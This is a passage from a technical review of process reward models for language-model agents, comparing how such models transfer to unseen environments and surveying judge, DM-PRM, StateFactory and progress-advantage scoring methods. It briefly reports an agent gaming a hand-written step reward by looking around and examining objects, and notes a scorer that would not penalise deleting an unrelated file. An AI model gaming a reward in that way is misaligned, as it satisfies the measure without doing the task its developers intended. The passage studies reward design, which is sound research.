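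*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model, the generator, to find such errors by rewriting a correct step of a solution. The generator gets a reward of +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct ones from the dataset. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't lose the ability to detect earlier kinds of error.

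Choosing steps with this PRM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the strongest rival PRM, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. Juneja and colleagues sampled at most five candidates per step, which optimizes against the PRM much less than hundreds of training updates would. Their method also needs an automatic check that the rewritten step is wrong, which they do by comparing it with a reference solution. An agent can often complete a task in many good ways, so a step that differs from the reference may still be sound, and the check would have to continue the task from that step to find out.

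## Transfer to environments absent from training

Published results are mixed on whether reward models work in environments absent from their training data. Xia and colleagues tested their PRM in six unseen environments, and it helped agents in most of them. Shen and colleagues trained each of their reward models on a single environment, and in other environments most of the models tracked an agent's progress less well than a step counter does. Gill and colleagues found that a model trained on other benchmarks predicted success less well than the same model without that training.

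### One PRM in six new environments

Xia and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter PRM on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then used it to guide an untuned Llama 3 8B in six other environments. The judge is the untrained model of the same size from their earlier tests. The last row weights each environment by its number of tasks.

| Unseen environment | Test tasks | One greedy attempt | Judge picks from 5 | PRM picks from 5 | Beam search with the PRM |
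|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 112 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 20 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| PDDL games | 60 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 60 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation | 40 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| Average | 317 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 60.6 |

The paper's main reported gain of 8.8 points covers nine environments, including three that supplied training data and account for 57% of the tasks. With Best-of-5, the average gain was larger in the six unseen environments (9.8 points) than in the three used for training (about 7.8).

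BabyAI accounts for two-thirds of the gain in the unseen environments. The score there rose by 18.5 points, about three standard errors, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But Xia and colleagues note that BabyAI resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so it is probably the easiest test of transfer among the six. Across the other five environments, the PRM raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0.

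The judge's column shows how much an agent can gain without a trained reward model. In Maze, the judge raised the number of solved mazes from 13 to 18, and the PRM raised it to 20. On ToolQuery, the judge did slightly better than the PRM. Training made the clearest difference in BabyAI, Jericho and the PDDL games, where the PRM beat the judge by about 10 to 12 points, although Jericho has only 20 games.

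In the PDDL games, picking one of five sampled attempts gave a lower score than a single greedy attempt, whichever model was used to pick. The sampled attempts may have been worse than the greedy one. Checking this would require scoring a random pick from the same five.

The PRM also helped other agents in these environments. Xia and colleagues tested it with six agents in all, each in six unseen environments, for 36 combinations. The PRM's pick scored higher than the agent's single attempt in 29 combinations, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Three of the five drops were in the PDDL games. The largest of the five was the 31.7-point drop for Qwen2.5 14B on ToolQuery, described earlier. Llama 3 70B improved in all six environments, by 1 to 20 points.

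### Single steps in new environments

Beam search is a stricter test of a PRM than Best-of-5 because it relies on the scores of unfinished attempts. Switching from Best-of-5 to beam search raised the average from 61.5 to 64.2 in the three seen environments, but by only 0.1 in the unseen ones, even though beam search tried many more actions. Among the unseen environments, results rose by 8 points in the PDDL games but fell slightly in Maze, ToolQuery and ToolOperation. The PRM's scores for unfinished attempts seem to help less outside the environments it trained on.

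Xia and colleagues also tested those scores directly. The people who built their test environments had divided each task into subgoals, so every state had a known degree of progress. Xia and colleagues took pairs of states whose progress differed by more than 0.3 and checked whether the model scored the more advanced state higher.

| Unseen environment | Judge | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 65.7% | 77.0% |
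| Jericho | 46.0% | 64.9% |
| PDDL games | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Maze | 65.8% | 94.7% |
| ToolQuery | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| ToolOperation | 42.1% | 57.9% |

The PRM averages 72% and the judge 62%, although the judge sees both states at once and the PRM scores each one alone. The ToolOperation figures are both multiples of 1/19, which suggests a very small test, so 11 correct answers against 8 is weak evidence of a difference. More advanced states tend to come later in an attempt, so a model that preferred longer records might do well here. The comparison includes no baseline that only counts steps, so it can't rule this out.

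Accuracy on pairs doesn't always predict which model chooses better attempts. In the PDDL games, the judge was more accurate on pairs, but the attempts it picked scored 10 points lower. The judge's input limit could explain the gap, because five of these long attempts have to fit in one prompt.

In a test even further from the training environments, Xia and colleagues used the PRM to choose among answers to mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 48.4% to 49.2% on harder mathematics and from 13.3% to 13.9% on programming contests. They conclude that the PRM has learned reasoning abilities common to all these tasks. The results don't support this conclusion, because choosing answers at random could also leave accuracy about the same.

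### Reward models trained on one environment each

Shen and colleagues (March 2026) trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of five environments and tested every model on all five. They trained the models with a ranking loss on the pairs of expert and random attempts described earlier. The table gives EPIC distances, where 0 is perfect and 0.707 means no correlation with the true rewards.

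| Trained on | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.305 | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | 0.242 | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | 0.472 | 0.556 |
| TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | 0.203 |
| All five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
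| Nothing (step counter) | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 |

The five single-environment models have an average distance of 0.29 (a correlation of roughly 0.84) in the environment they trained on and 0.60 (a correlation of roughly 0.28) in the others. The step counter's average distance is 0.54 (a correlation of about 0.42).

Only 4 of the 20 results in unseen environments beat the step counter. The only wide margin is the ALFWorld model's in TextWorld, the engine ALFWorld runs on. The TextWorld model barely beats the step counter in ALFWorld.

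The model trained on WebShop's shopping pages transferred worst. Its scores had almost no correlation with progress in ALFWorld, BlocksWorld or TextWorld.

Shen and colleagues report an average rise in error of 138%, but it's unclear how they calculated it. The average distance in the table rises by 109%, and averaging each model's percentage rise gives 132%. The rise also varies widely between models. The TextWorld model's error triples, while the BlocksWorld model's rises by only 15%, mainly because that model is already poor at BlocksWorld.

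Some of the rise may come from overlap between training and test tasks. The 336 ALFWorld test tasks come from ALFWorld's training set, and the data description includes no step to exclude them from the reward models' training. If they were included, the distance of 0.212 is too low and the rise from training environments to unseen ones is overstated. Overlap is less likely for ScienceWorld, whose test tasks come from its own test set. Overlap wouldn't affect the distances in unseen environments, so the reward models would still compare unfavourably with the step counter there.

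A critic with 1 billion parameters from a separate project, trained on that project's data, did even worse in the same comparison. Its average distance was 0.738, which corresponds to a slightly negative correlation. In TextWorld the distance was 0.896, so its scores mostly fell as the agent made progress.

The model trained on all five environments has an average distance of 0.282 on those same environments. This shows that a single 1.5-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to score all five, but not how it would do in a sixth. Shen and colleagues don't report training on four environments and testing on the fifth, which would have been much closer to what Xia and colleagues did.

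### A small model that gets labelled examples

Gill and colleagues (October 2026) took a different approach. Their model, Precog-RM, predicts whether an attempt will succeed by comparing it with earlier attempts at the same task:

1. A ready-made text encoder turns each action and each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers. Training never changes this encoder.
2. A small transformer with two layers combines these lists into one vector of 128 numbers for the whole attempt.
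3. The program averages the vectors of four successful attempts at the task, and separately those of four failed ones.
4. It measures the new attempt's distance d₊ from the average success and d₋ from the average failure, and predicts

P(success) = e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋))

If the new attempt is at a distance of 1 from the average success and 2 from the average failure, the predicted chance of success is 73%.

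The model therefore gets eight labelled attempts at every test task, even on a benchmark absent from its training. This makes transfer easier for it than for Xia's PRM, which gets no labelled attempts.

Reward models performed only moderately worse on agents absent from training, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) within each task. Models trained on one agent's attempts averaged 0.795 on other agents' attempts, and models trained on two agents averaged 0.835 on the third. The AUC was about 0.86 when the tested agent had supplied the training attempts.

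The variety of agents is probably not the only cause of the improvement, though Gill and colleagues credit variety alone because all the agents work on the same tasks. A second agent also adds attempts and can add tasks. Training uses only tasks where an agent has at least eight successes and eight failures, and different agents meet that condition on different tasks.

New benchmarks were another matter.

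| Trained on | τ²-Bench (customer service) | BFCL (function calls) | AgentClinic (medical cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCL | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| τ²-Bench and BFCL | 0.919 | 0.872 | 0.623 |
| τ²-Bench and AgentClinic | 0.915 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| BFCL and AgentClinic | 0.816 | 0.869 | 0.798 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
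| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

In all nine results on benchmarks absent from training, the trained transformer scored lower than one with random weights. The untrained model does well because the text encoder already places similar attempts close together, and the labelled examples show which region means success. Training on another benchmark makes the transformer lose some of that information. Training on two other benchmarks instead of one helped a little on τ²-Bench but hardly at all on the medical cases.

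In a smaller experiment in the same paper, run with a single random seed, the damage grew with training. The model was trained on τ²-Bench attempts by one agent.

| Training episodes | New tasks, same benchmark and agent | Other two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| 4,000 | 0.906 | 0.687 |
| 8,000 | 0.891 | 0.661 |

Between 800 and 8,000 training episodes, results on new τ²-Bench tasks hardly changed, while results on the other benchmarks kept falling. A developer who checked only held-out τ²-Bench tasks would have seen no reason to stop at 800. Dropout didn't improve transfer. Turning it off, from the usual rate of 0.3, changed the result on the other benchmarks from 0.687 to 0.689.

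### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Xia and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Gill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, with LoRA | Two-layer transformer on a fixed text encoder |
| Training data | Values from tree search | Expert attempts against random ones | Final outcomes of agents' attempts |
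| Training environments | Three | One | One or two |
| Test | Pick the best of five attempts at a task | Follow progress step by step | Separate successes from failures at a task |
| Compared with | One greedy attempt, prompted judge | Step counter | The same model untrained |

Much of the disagreement may come from the tests and baselines. A reward model can be quite inaccurate and still improve Best-of-5, which picks the highest-scoring of five attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, and the model scores a random success above a random failure only 59% of the time. If the scores of successes and failures each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, Best-of-5 raises success from 50% to about 59%. This gain is close to the average in Xia's unseen environments.

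A correlation of 0.28, the rough average for Shen's models in unseen environments, implies about the same level of accuracy. If predictions and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the model puts a random pair in the right order with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 59% for ρ = 0.28. Xia's PRM got 72% on its pairs of states, but those pairs exclude close calls. Leaving out close calls would raise 59% to roughly 64%, if the standard deviation of progress is about a third. The two PRMs are therefore closer in accuracy than the contrast between their headlines suggests, though Xia's still looks better.

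Gill's trained models also score well above chance on unseen benchmarks, with areas under the curve between 0.62 and 0.82. Using them for Best-of-5 selection would probably help an agent more than picking at random. The results still count as a failure of transfer because an untrained model given the same labelled examples does better.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Shen's test, telling an expert from an agent that acts at random, should be much easier than telling a success from a near miss by the same agent. A model with a correlation of only 0.28 on Shen's test might do no better than chance at the harder task.

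The choice of labels probably matters too, and Xia's experiments offer some evidence. Xia's implicit reward model learned from final rewards instead of tree-search values. Its Best-of-5 score averaged 52.6 across the six unseen environments, about the same as the untrained judge's 52.9 and far below the explicit PRM's 60.5. The implicit and explicit models had the same size and training environments, so neither factor can explain the gap between them, but they differ in more than their labels.

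Expert-and-random pairs may transfer badly because a model can often tell the two records apart by a stock phrase, such as "You heat" in the earlier potato example. Tree search records a competent agent's attempts, which can fail for many different reasons, so a model has to use more of the record to predict which attempts succeed. Xia and colleagues didn't train on expert-and-random pairs, and Shen and colleagues didn't use tree search, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

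Model size may affect transfer, but none of the three studies isolated its effect by training two sizes of language model on the same labels and testing both in unseen environments. An 8-billion-parameter model starts training with more knowledge of language and everyday objects than a smaller one, which should help it interpret an unfamiliar environment.

The number of training environments seems to matter less. Xia's single-environment PRMs were mostly weaker than the PRM trained on the combined environments, but they still tended to help in other environments, so training on a single environment doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

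Similarity between the training and test environments explains differences in transfer within each study better than differences between studies. It fits the large gain in BabyAI and the WebShop model's failure in text games. Yet Shen's ALFWorld and ScienceWorld models were no better than a step counter in each other's environments, give or take 0.03, although both environments involve moving around rooms and handling objects. Gill's models trained on function calls also did badly on customer service, even though the agent uses function calls there too.

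Two experiments would do much to settle this. The first is to train a 1.5-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and test all four in BabyAI and the PDDL games, which would separate the effect of model size from that of the labels. The second is to swap the tests, by computing EPIC distances for Xia's PRM in BlocksWorld and TextWorld and using Shen's models to choose among five attempts in BabyAI. The second needs little new training because Xia and colleagues have released their code and data.

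### Do reward models transfer better than policies?

Xia and colleagues claim more broadly that training a reward model is a more robust way to improve an agent than training its policy. They argue that fine-tuning a policy raises the probability of the exact action sequences in the training data and lowers the probability of others that might have worked elsewhere. A reward model learns values instead, so it should depend less on particular wording.

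One study tested transfer by fine-tuning policies and reward models on one environment at a time. The fine-tuned policies improved only in the environment they were trained on and got worse elsewhere, while the reward models mostly improved results elsewhere too. Reward models also outperformed fine-tuned policies when both were trained on about 4,000 examples, and again with about 48,000.

Four of the five published fine-tuned agents in the comparison also score lower than an untuned Llama 3 8B on both Jericho and the PDDL games, which none of the five had trained on. The untuned model scores 22.5 on Jericho and 37.7 on the PDDL games. The exception, AgentRefine, was trained to correct its own mistakes. It scores 32.3 and 37.8 with one attempt per task, compared with 30.0 and 33.3 for the untuned model when the PRM picked from five attempts. So how a policy is trained matters at least as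 much as whether one trains a policy or a reward model.

Part of the reward model's advantage comes from how the agent uses it. Best-of-5 leaves the policy unchanged, so a reward model that has learned nothing useful is equivalent to picking at random. A reward model hurts performance only if its scores are worse than random, as they may have been for Qwen2.5 14B on ToolQuery. A badly fine-tuned policy, by contrast, may issue ALFWorld commands in a maze and fail every time.

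The policies in Xia's experiment learned by imitating successful attempts. Policies trained by reinforcement learning are a stronger baseline. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. In SearchQA, one of the five environments, the agent answers questions using a search engine. The table gives the change in score compared with the untrained agent.

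| Trained in | 3B agent, same environment | 3B agent, other four | 7B agent, same environment | 7B agent, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, agents also improved in environments absent from training, but by less than a tenth as much as in the training environment. Some of this improvement came from better search queries. Before training, agents in WebShop pasted the whole instruction into the search box. Training on SearchQA taught them to search for the key details, which raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's WebShop score by 18.5 points.

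Training the same agent in BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi, Guo and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. A PRM whose training records always include such a list could develop a similar dependence and score steps less accurately in an environment that doesn't provide one.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that reinforcement learning in one environment lowered Llama 3.1 8B's success in 16 of 18 tests in other environments. The paper gives two different sets of WebShop scores for agents trained in ALFWorld, but success fell in both.

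The starting models had already been trained in some of those environments, so part of the fall is forgetting. In 7 of the tests, the agent had never trained in the environment. Success fell in 5 of these, and the average change across all 7 was a drop of 4.3 points. The largest drop was in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, from 25.8% to 10.8%.

Liu and colleagues found that a training environment did less harm to agents' performance in other environments when its observations contained more text and its tasks needed longer plans. They compared only four environments and call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Similar wording and realistic settings didn't predict which training environments did the least harm. Agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing a box across a grid, kept more of their ability in ScienceWorld than agents trained in ALFWorld.

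They then tested one of these factors by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. For example, they told a household agent that the wall was painted blue. When training started from the model that had first imitated expert and self-generated attempts, the added text raised success in other environments by a relative 6% to 33%.

A developer could likewise add noise to a PRM's training records, which takes little effort. The noise might keep the PRM from relying on incidental details such as a detour to a particular drawer. It wouldn't remove the "You heat" shortcut, because that phrase would still appear almost only in the successful records.

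These results support part of Xia's claim. Policies trained by imitation often lose ability in new environments, while those trained by reinforcement learning gain or lose a few points. The PRM's average gain of 9.8 points is larger, but it was measured with five attempts per task after training on three environments, whereas the reinforcement learning policies had one attempt and one training environment.

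A fair test would train a policy and a PRM from the same starting model, in the same environments, using the same number of actions to collect data. The trained policy and the PRM-guided agent would then each get five attempts at every task in a new environment. The trained policy would need a way to choose among its attempts, such as the untrained judge. Comparing each agent's chosen attempt with one picked at random would show how much the selection added. A PRM can also guide a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so that combination should be tested too.

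## Scoring steps in an environment with no training data

A PRM trained elsewhere can do worse than a step counter in a new environment. Someone who needs step scores there can use a ready-made model as the scorer, or collect some data and train on it. Some of these methods can score a step while the attempt is running, which helps in choosing the next action. Others can score steps only after the attempt has finished, which is enough for training an agent.

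### Ask a language model for a progress score

The simplest method is a prompted judge. At each step, Shen and colleagues give a language model the task and the full record up to that step, and ask it to rate the agent's progress as a whole number from 0 to 100. In one version of the prompt, they ask the model to analyze the record first, and in another they forbid analysis and ask for an immediate score.

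They tested Qwen3-14B both ways. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, only at low and medium effort, never with reasoning off. The table gives EPIC distances on the same expert and random attempts as before.

| Scorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
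| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory (described below) | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| Step counter | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |

Reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's average correlation with the true rewards from about 0.64 to 0.76, and helped most in ScienceWorld and TextWorld. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium made almost no difference. On average, all four judges did much better than the models trained on a single environment did in other environments, where those models' average distance was 0.60. Qwen3-14B without reasoning was the only judge that did worse than the step counter, and only in ScienceWorld.

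Telling an expert from a random agent is easy, but predicting whether an ordinary agent succeeded is harder. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this prediction for attempts by four ordinary agents on τ²-bench. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.82 on retail tasks and 0.64 on airline tasks, so a judge that works well in one customer-service setting may be mediocre in another.

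The cost per step rises with the length of the record. In the earlier example of a 20-step attempt, separate requests for every step use 41,500 input tokens, or about 2,100 per step, plus the judge's output. A single request after the attempt ends is cheaper. Fan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 find the first error in each of several hundred records this way. They paid between 1.1 and 2.7 cents per record, and each request typically took 7 to 10 seconds.

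Shen and colleagues describe the judges' scores as discrete and volatile. This makes it harder for the agent to choose between two similar actions, which may get the same round number.

### Ask one yes-or-no question per step

DM-PRM, published by Fan and colleagues in November 2026, is the method behind the progress probabilities described earlier. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. The procedure is as follows:

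1. Let the agent make eight attempts at a task.
2. Send the decision model the task, the first observation and a log of each attempt's actions and replies. The last line of the log gives the outcome.
3. Ask of every step whether it made progress toward completing the task. The question for ALFWorld counts going to an unsearched place as progress, but not repeating a step or handling an object the task doesn't need.
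4. Standardise the probabilities within the task and add them to the advantage that the reinforcement learning method has already computed.

For a step with probability p, the last stage is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A = A_RL + w · c

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities over all steps of the eight attempts, and w sets the weight of the step credit c. The floor of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from turning into large credits when all the scores are nearly equal.

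Suppose μ is 0.20 and σ is 0.25. Taking the right mug, with a probability of 0.90, gets a credit of 2.8. A pointless look around the room, with a probability of 0.05, gets a credit of −0.6.

Fan and colleagues added the credit to three reinforcement learning methods and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each. GiGPO and GraphGPO already give some credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The table shows success rates in percent without and with DM-PRM.

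| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gains are largest for GRPO, which has no step-level signal of its own. The WebShop column uses the split described earlier, in which training and test goals overlap. When Fan and colleagues kept the test goals out of training, GRPO reached 69.2% and GRPO with DM-PRM reached 77.0%, in one run each. That is a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 13.1 on the overlapping split.

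The same recipe failed at first in WebShop. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 overall. Credit was measured against the overall mean, so nearly every purchase got negative credit. In a pilot run of 128 attempts per round, the number ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds of training.

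Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. A purchase scored 0.15 then gets a positive credit, because most purchases score lower. They also lowered w from 1 to 0.3. Anyone using the method in a new environment can check for this problem before training by averaging the scores for each kind of action. If the actions that finish a task score below the overall mean, the agent will learn from the credits to avoid them.

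Scoring costs about 4 cents per thousand steps. The requests for a complete ALFWorld training run cost less than $20, and waiting for the answers took under 2% of the training time.

A hand-written rule would need even fewer resources, but it did badly. Fan and colleagues scored each valid step 1 if it had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and all other steps 0. After 60 rounds, the agent solved 11% of tasks in seen rooms, compared with 37% with plain GRPO and 72% with the decision model. The agent had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule.

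The decision model is closed and its training data is unknown, so that data may include ALFWorld or WebShop. The model's input also includes how each attempt ended. On ALFWorld, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores, while the kind of step explained 39%, so the scores don't merely repeat the result. The experiments show that DM-PRM can help train an agent on finished attempts, but they don't show that it can choose the next action during a live attempt.

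Each environment also needs its own question. The ALFWorld question worked as first written. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings, using scripted attempts whose good and bad steps they already knew. This is far less work than labelling a training set, but it requires someone who knows the environment.

### Compare the current state with the goal

StateFactory, which Shen and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has a language model describe the current state and the goal as lists of objects with attributes. A program, rather than a model, then computes the score from how similar the two lists are. For the task "heat some mug and put it in cabinet", it would work roughly like this:

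In the extraction step, the language model updates its list of relevant objects after each action. For example, when the agent picks up mug 1, the mug's location changes from "on countertop 1" to "in hand". Objects out of sight keep their last known attributes. The prompt tells the model not to copy anything from the goal, because it might otherwise record the mug as hot before the agent has heated it. A second prompt removes details irrelevant to the task.

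**Goal interpretation.** The model turns the instruction into conditions that must hold at the end, here a mug with "temperature: hot" and "location: in cabinet". Once the agent has seen mug 1, the goal can name that mug. The prompt doesn't allow intermediate states such as "the microwave is open", because they aren't part of the instruction.

**Matching.** A small text-embedding model turns each name and attribute into a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how similar any two are. For a goal object g and an object e in the current state, the match is

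match(g, e) = sim(names) × average of sim(attributes)

The program takes the similarity of the best match for each goal object and averages these values. The next table uses made-up similarities and assumes that "mug" and "mug 1" match perfectly.

| Moment | Temperature | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2, holding the mug | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| After step 3, at the microwave | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
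| After step 4, mug heated | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| After step 6, hot mug in the cabinet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The program has no temperature on record after step 2, so it compares "hot" with the attribute whose name is most similar, here the location, and gets a low similarity. Walking to the microwave in step 3 gets no credit because it changes neither attribute, although the agent can't heat the mug without it. Logging in before posting a comment would have the same problem.

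Multiplying by the similarity of the names is meant to keep the wrong object from scoring well. If "mug" and "cup" have a similarity of 0.6, a hot cup in the cabinet scores 0.60. The right mug would score 1.00 there, but holding it while it is cold scores only 0.20. The scores therefore depend heavily on the embedding model. Replacing Shen and colleagues' model with embedding-gemma-300m raised the average EPIC distance from 0.30 to 0.45.

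With gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, StateFactory has an average distance of 0.297, against 0.322 for the best judge. It beats the judge in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, but loses to it in BlocksWorld and TextWorld. This small lead disappears under other settings. At low effort, StateFactory's distance rises to 0.36, while the judge's barely changes, at 0.324. With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory's distance rises to 0.58, which is worse than the step counter and much worse than using Qwen3-14B directly as a judge. Errors probably accumulate over the long chain of extraction prompts when the model is weaker.

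The structure itself helps. When Shen and colleagues compared raw observations with the goal, the distance was 0.57. Rewriting the observations as relevant sentences reduced it to 0.43. Grouping the sentences by object reduced it to 0.35, and separating the attributes reduced it to 0.30.

StateFactory can also guide an agent. A prompted model first shortlists three actions, or five in ScienceWorld, and the program estimates how much each would raise the score, with a penalty for repetition. The agent sees these estimates before choosing an action. Success rose from 34.3% to 56.0% on ALFWorld, from 85% to 93% on BlocksWorld and from 22.6% to 35.0% on ScienceWorld.

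The ALFWorld percentages fit 46 and 75 solved games out of 134, so the gain is too large to be due to chance. But the unguided agent had neither the shortlist nor the repetition penalty, and both could help an agent that tends to repeat itself. Giving it the same shortlist with the judge's scores would have shown how much comparing states added.

StateFactory prompts a reasoning model three times per step, so scoring three candidate actions could take nine prompts. Because the prompts contain a running summary instead of every past observation, compute per step should grow more slowly over long attempts than it does for a judge.

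Its main weakness is that the goal has to be written as a final state. This works for "put a hot mug in the cabinet", but not easily for "don't cancel the booking unless the rules allow it". The score also covers only the objects in the goal, so an agent that deletes an unrelated file along the way isn't penalized.

### Compare an agent with its starting model

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (June 2026) proposes "progress advantage", which scores a step from the ratio of the probabilities that two existing versions of a language model assign to it, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Implicit PRMs use a similar ratio but must first be trained on outcomes.

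Reinforcement learning usually penalises moving away from the starting policy π_ref, so the best policy has the same form as in Choudhury's update, with β again the strength of the penalty:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β · ln[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − β · ln Z(s)

The last term, β · ln Z(s), is the state's value under this objective, with the penalty already subtracted, so the right-hand side is an advantage.

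Suppose the starting model takes the mug or the cup with probability 0.5 each, the Q-values are 0.70 and 0.20, and β is 0.5. Under the formula, the trained model takes the mug with probability 0.73 and the cup with probability 0.27. The advantage computed from these probabilities is 0.5 × ln(0.73/0.5) = +0.19 for the mug and 0.5 × ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.31 for the cup. The two advantages differ by 0.50, as the Q-values do.

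The ratio is an advantage even if the environment's replies are partly random. Earlier work on mathematics interpreted it as a reward, which is valid only if the replies are deterministic.

A developer runs both models over the recorded attempt and subtracts one model's log-probability for each token from the other's. The step score is the average of these differences over the step's tokens. Comparing lowest step scores worked well for choosing between complete attempts, and it penalises an attempt with one bad step.

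The paper tested this with Best-of-8 on four benchmarks: WebShop, multi-turn function calls from BFCL, airline tasks from τ²-bench, and AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks. ThinkPRM was trained on multi-step reasoning and WildReward on real conversations with users. The table gives average success rates in percent for two agents.

| How the attempt is chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
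| Random pick | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One greedy attempt | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect pick | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Progress advantage closes about half of the gap between picking an attempt at random and always picking the best one, while the trained models close almost none of it. Most of the gain comes from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL, the chosen attempt is no better than a single greedy attempt, and on AgentDojo it is worse, despite using eight times as much compute. Neither trained model learned from attempts in these environments, so the result is stronger evidence that they transfer badly than that PRMs in general work badly.

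Progress advantage predicted whether an attempt succeeded with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.69 on retail tasks. It did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on airline tasks but clearly worse on retail tasks. The best of the trained reward models averaged 0.52 on airline tasks and 0.60 on retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so these figures may partly reflect how well each method recognises easy tasks.

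The two models can score an agent built on a different model. When the Gemma4-4B pair scored airline attempts, the area under the curve was 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.73 for Qwen3-14B. A pair of open models can therefore score an agent available only through a company's service, as long as the agent's actions are recorded.

Scoring takes two passes over the text and generates no new text, so with small models it uses much less compute than a reasoning judge. The right pair of models is hard to find because companies rarely release the exact checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began, so most users have to substitute the base model.

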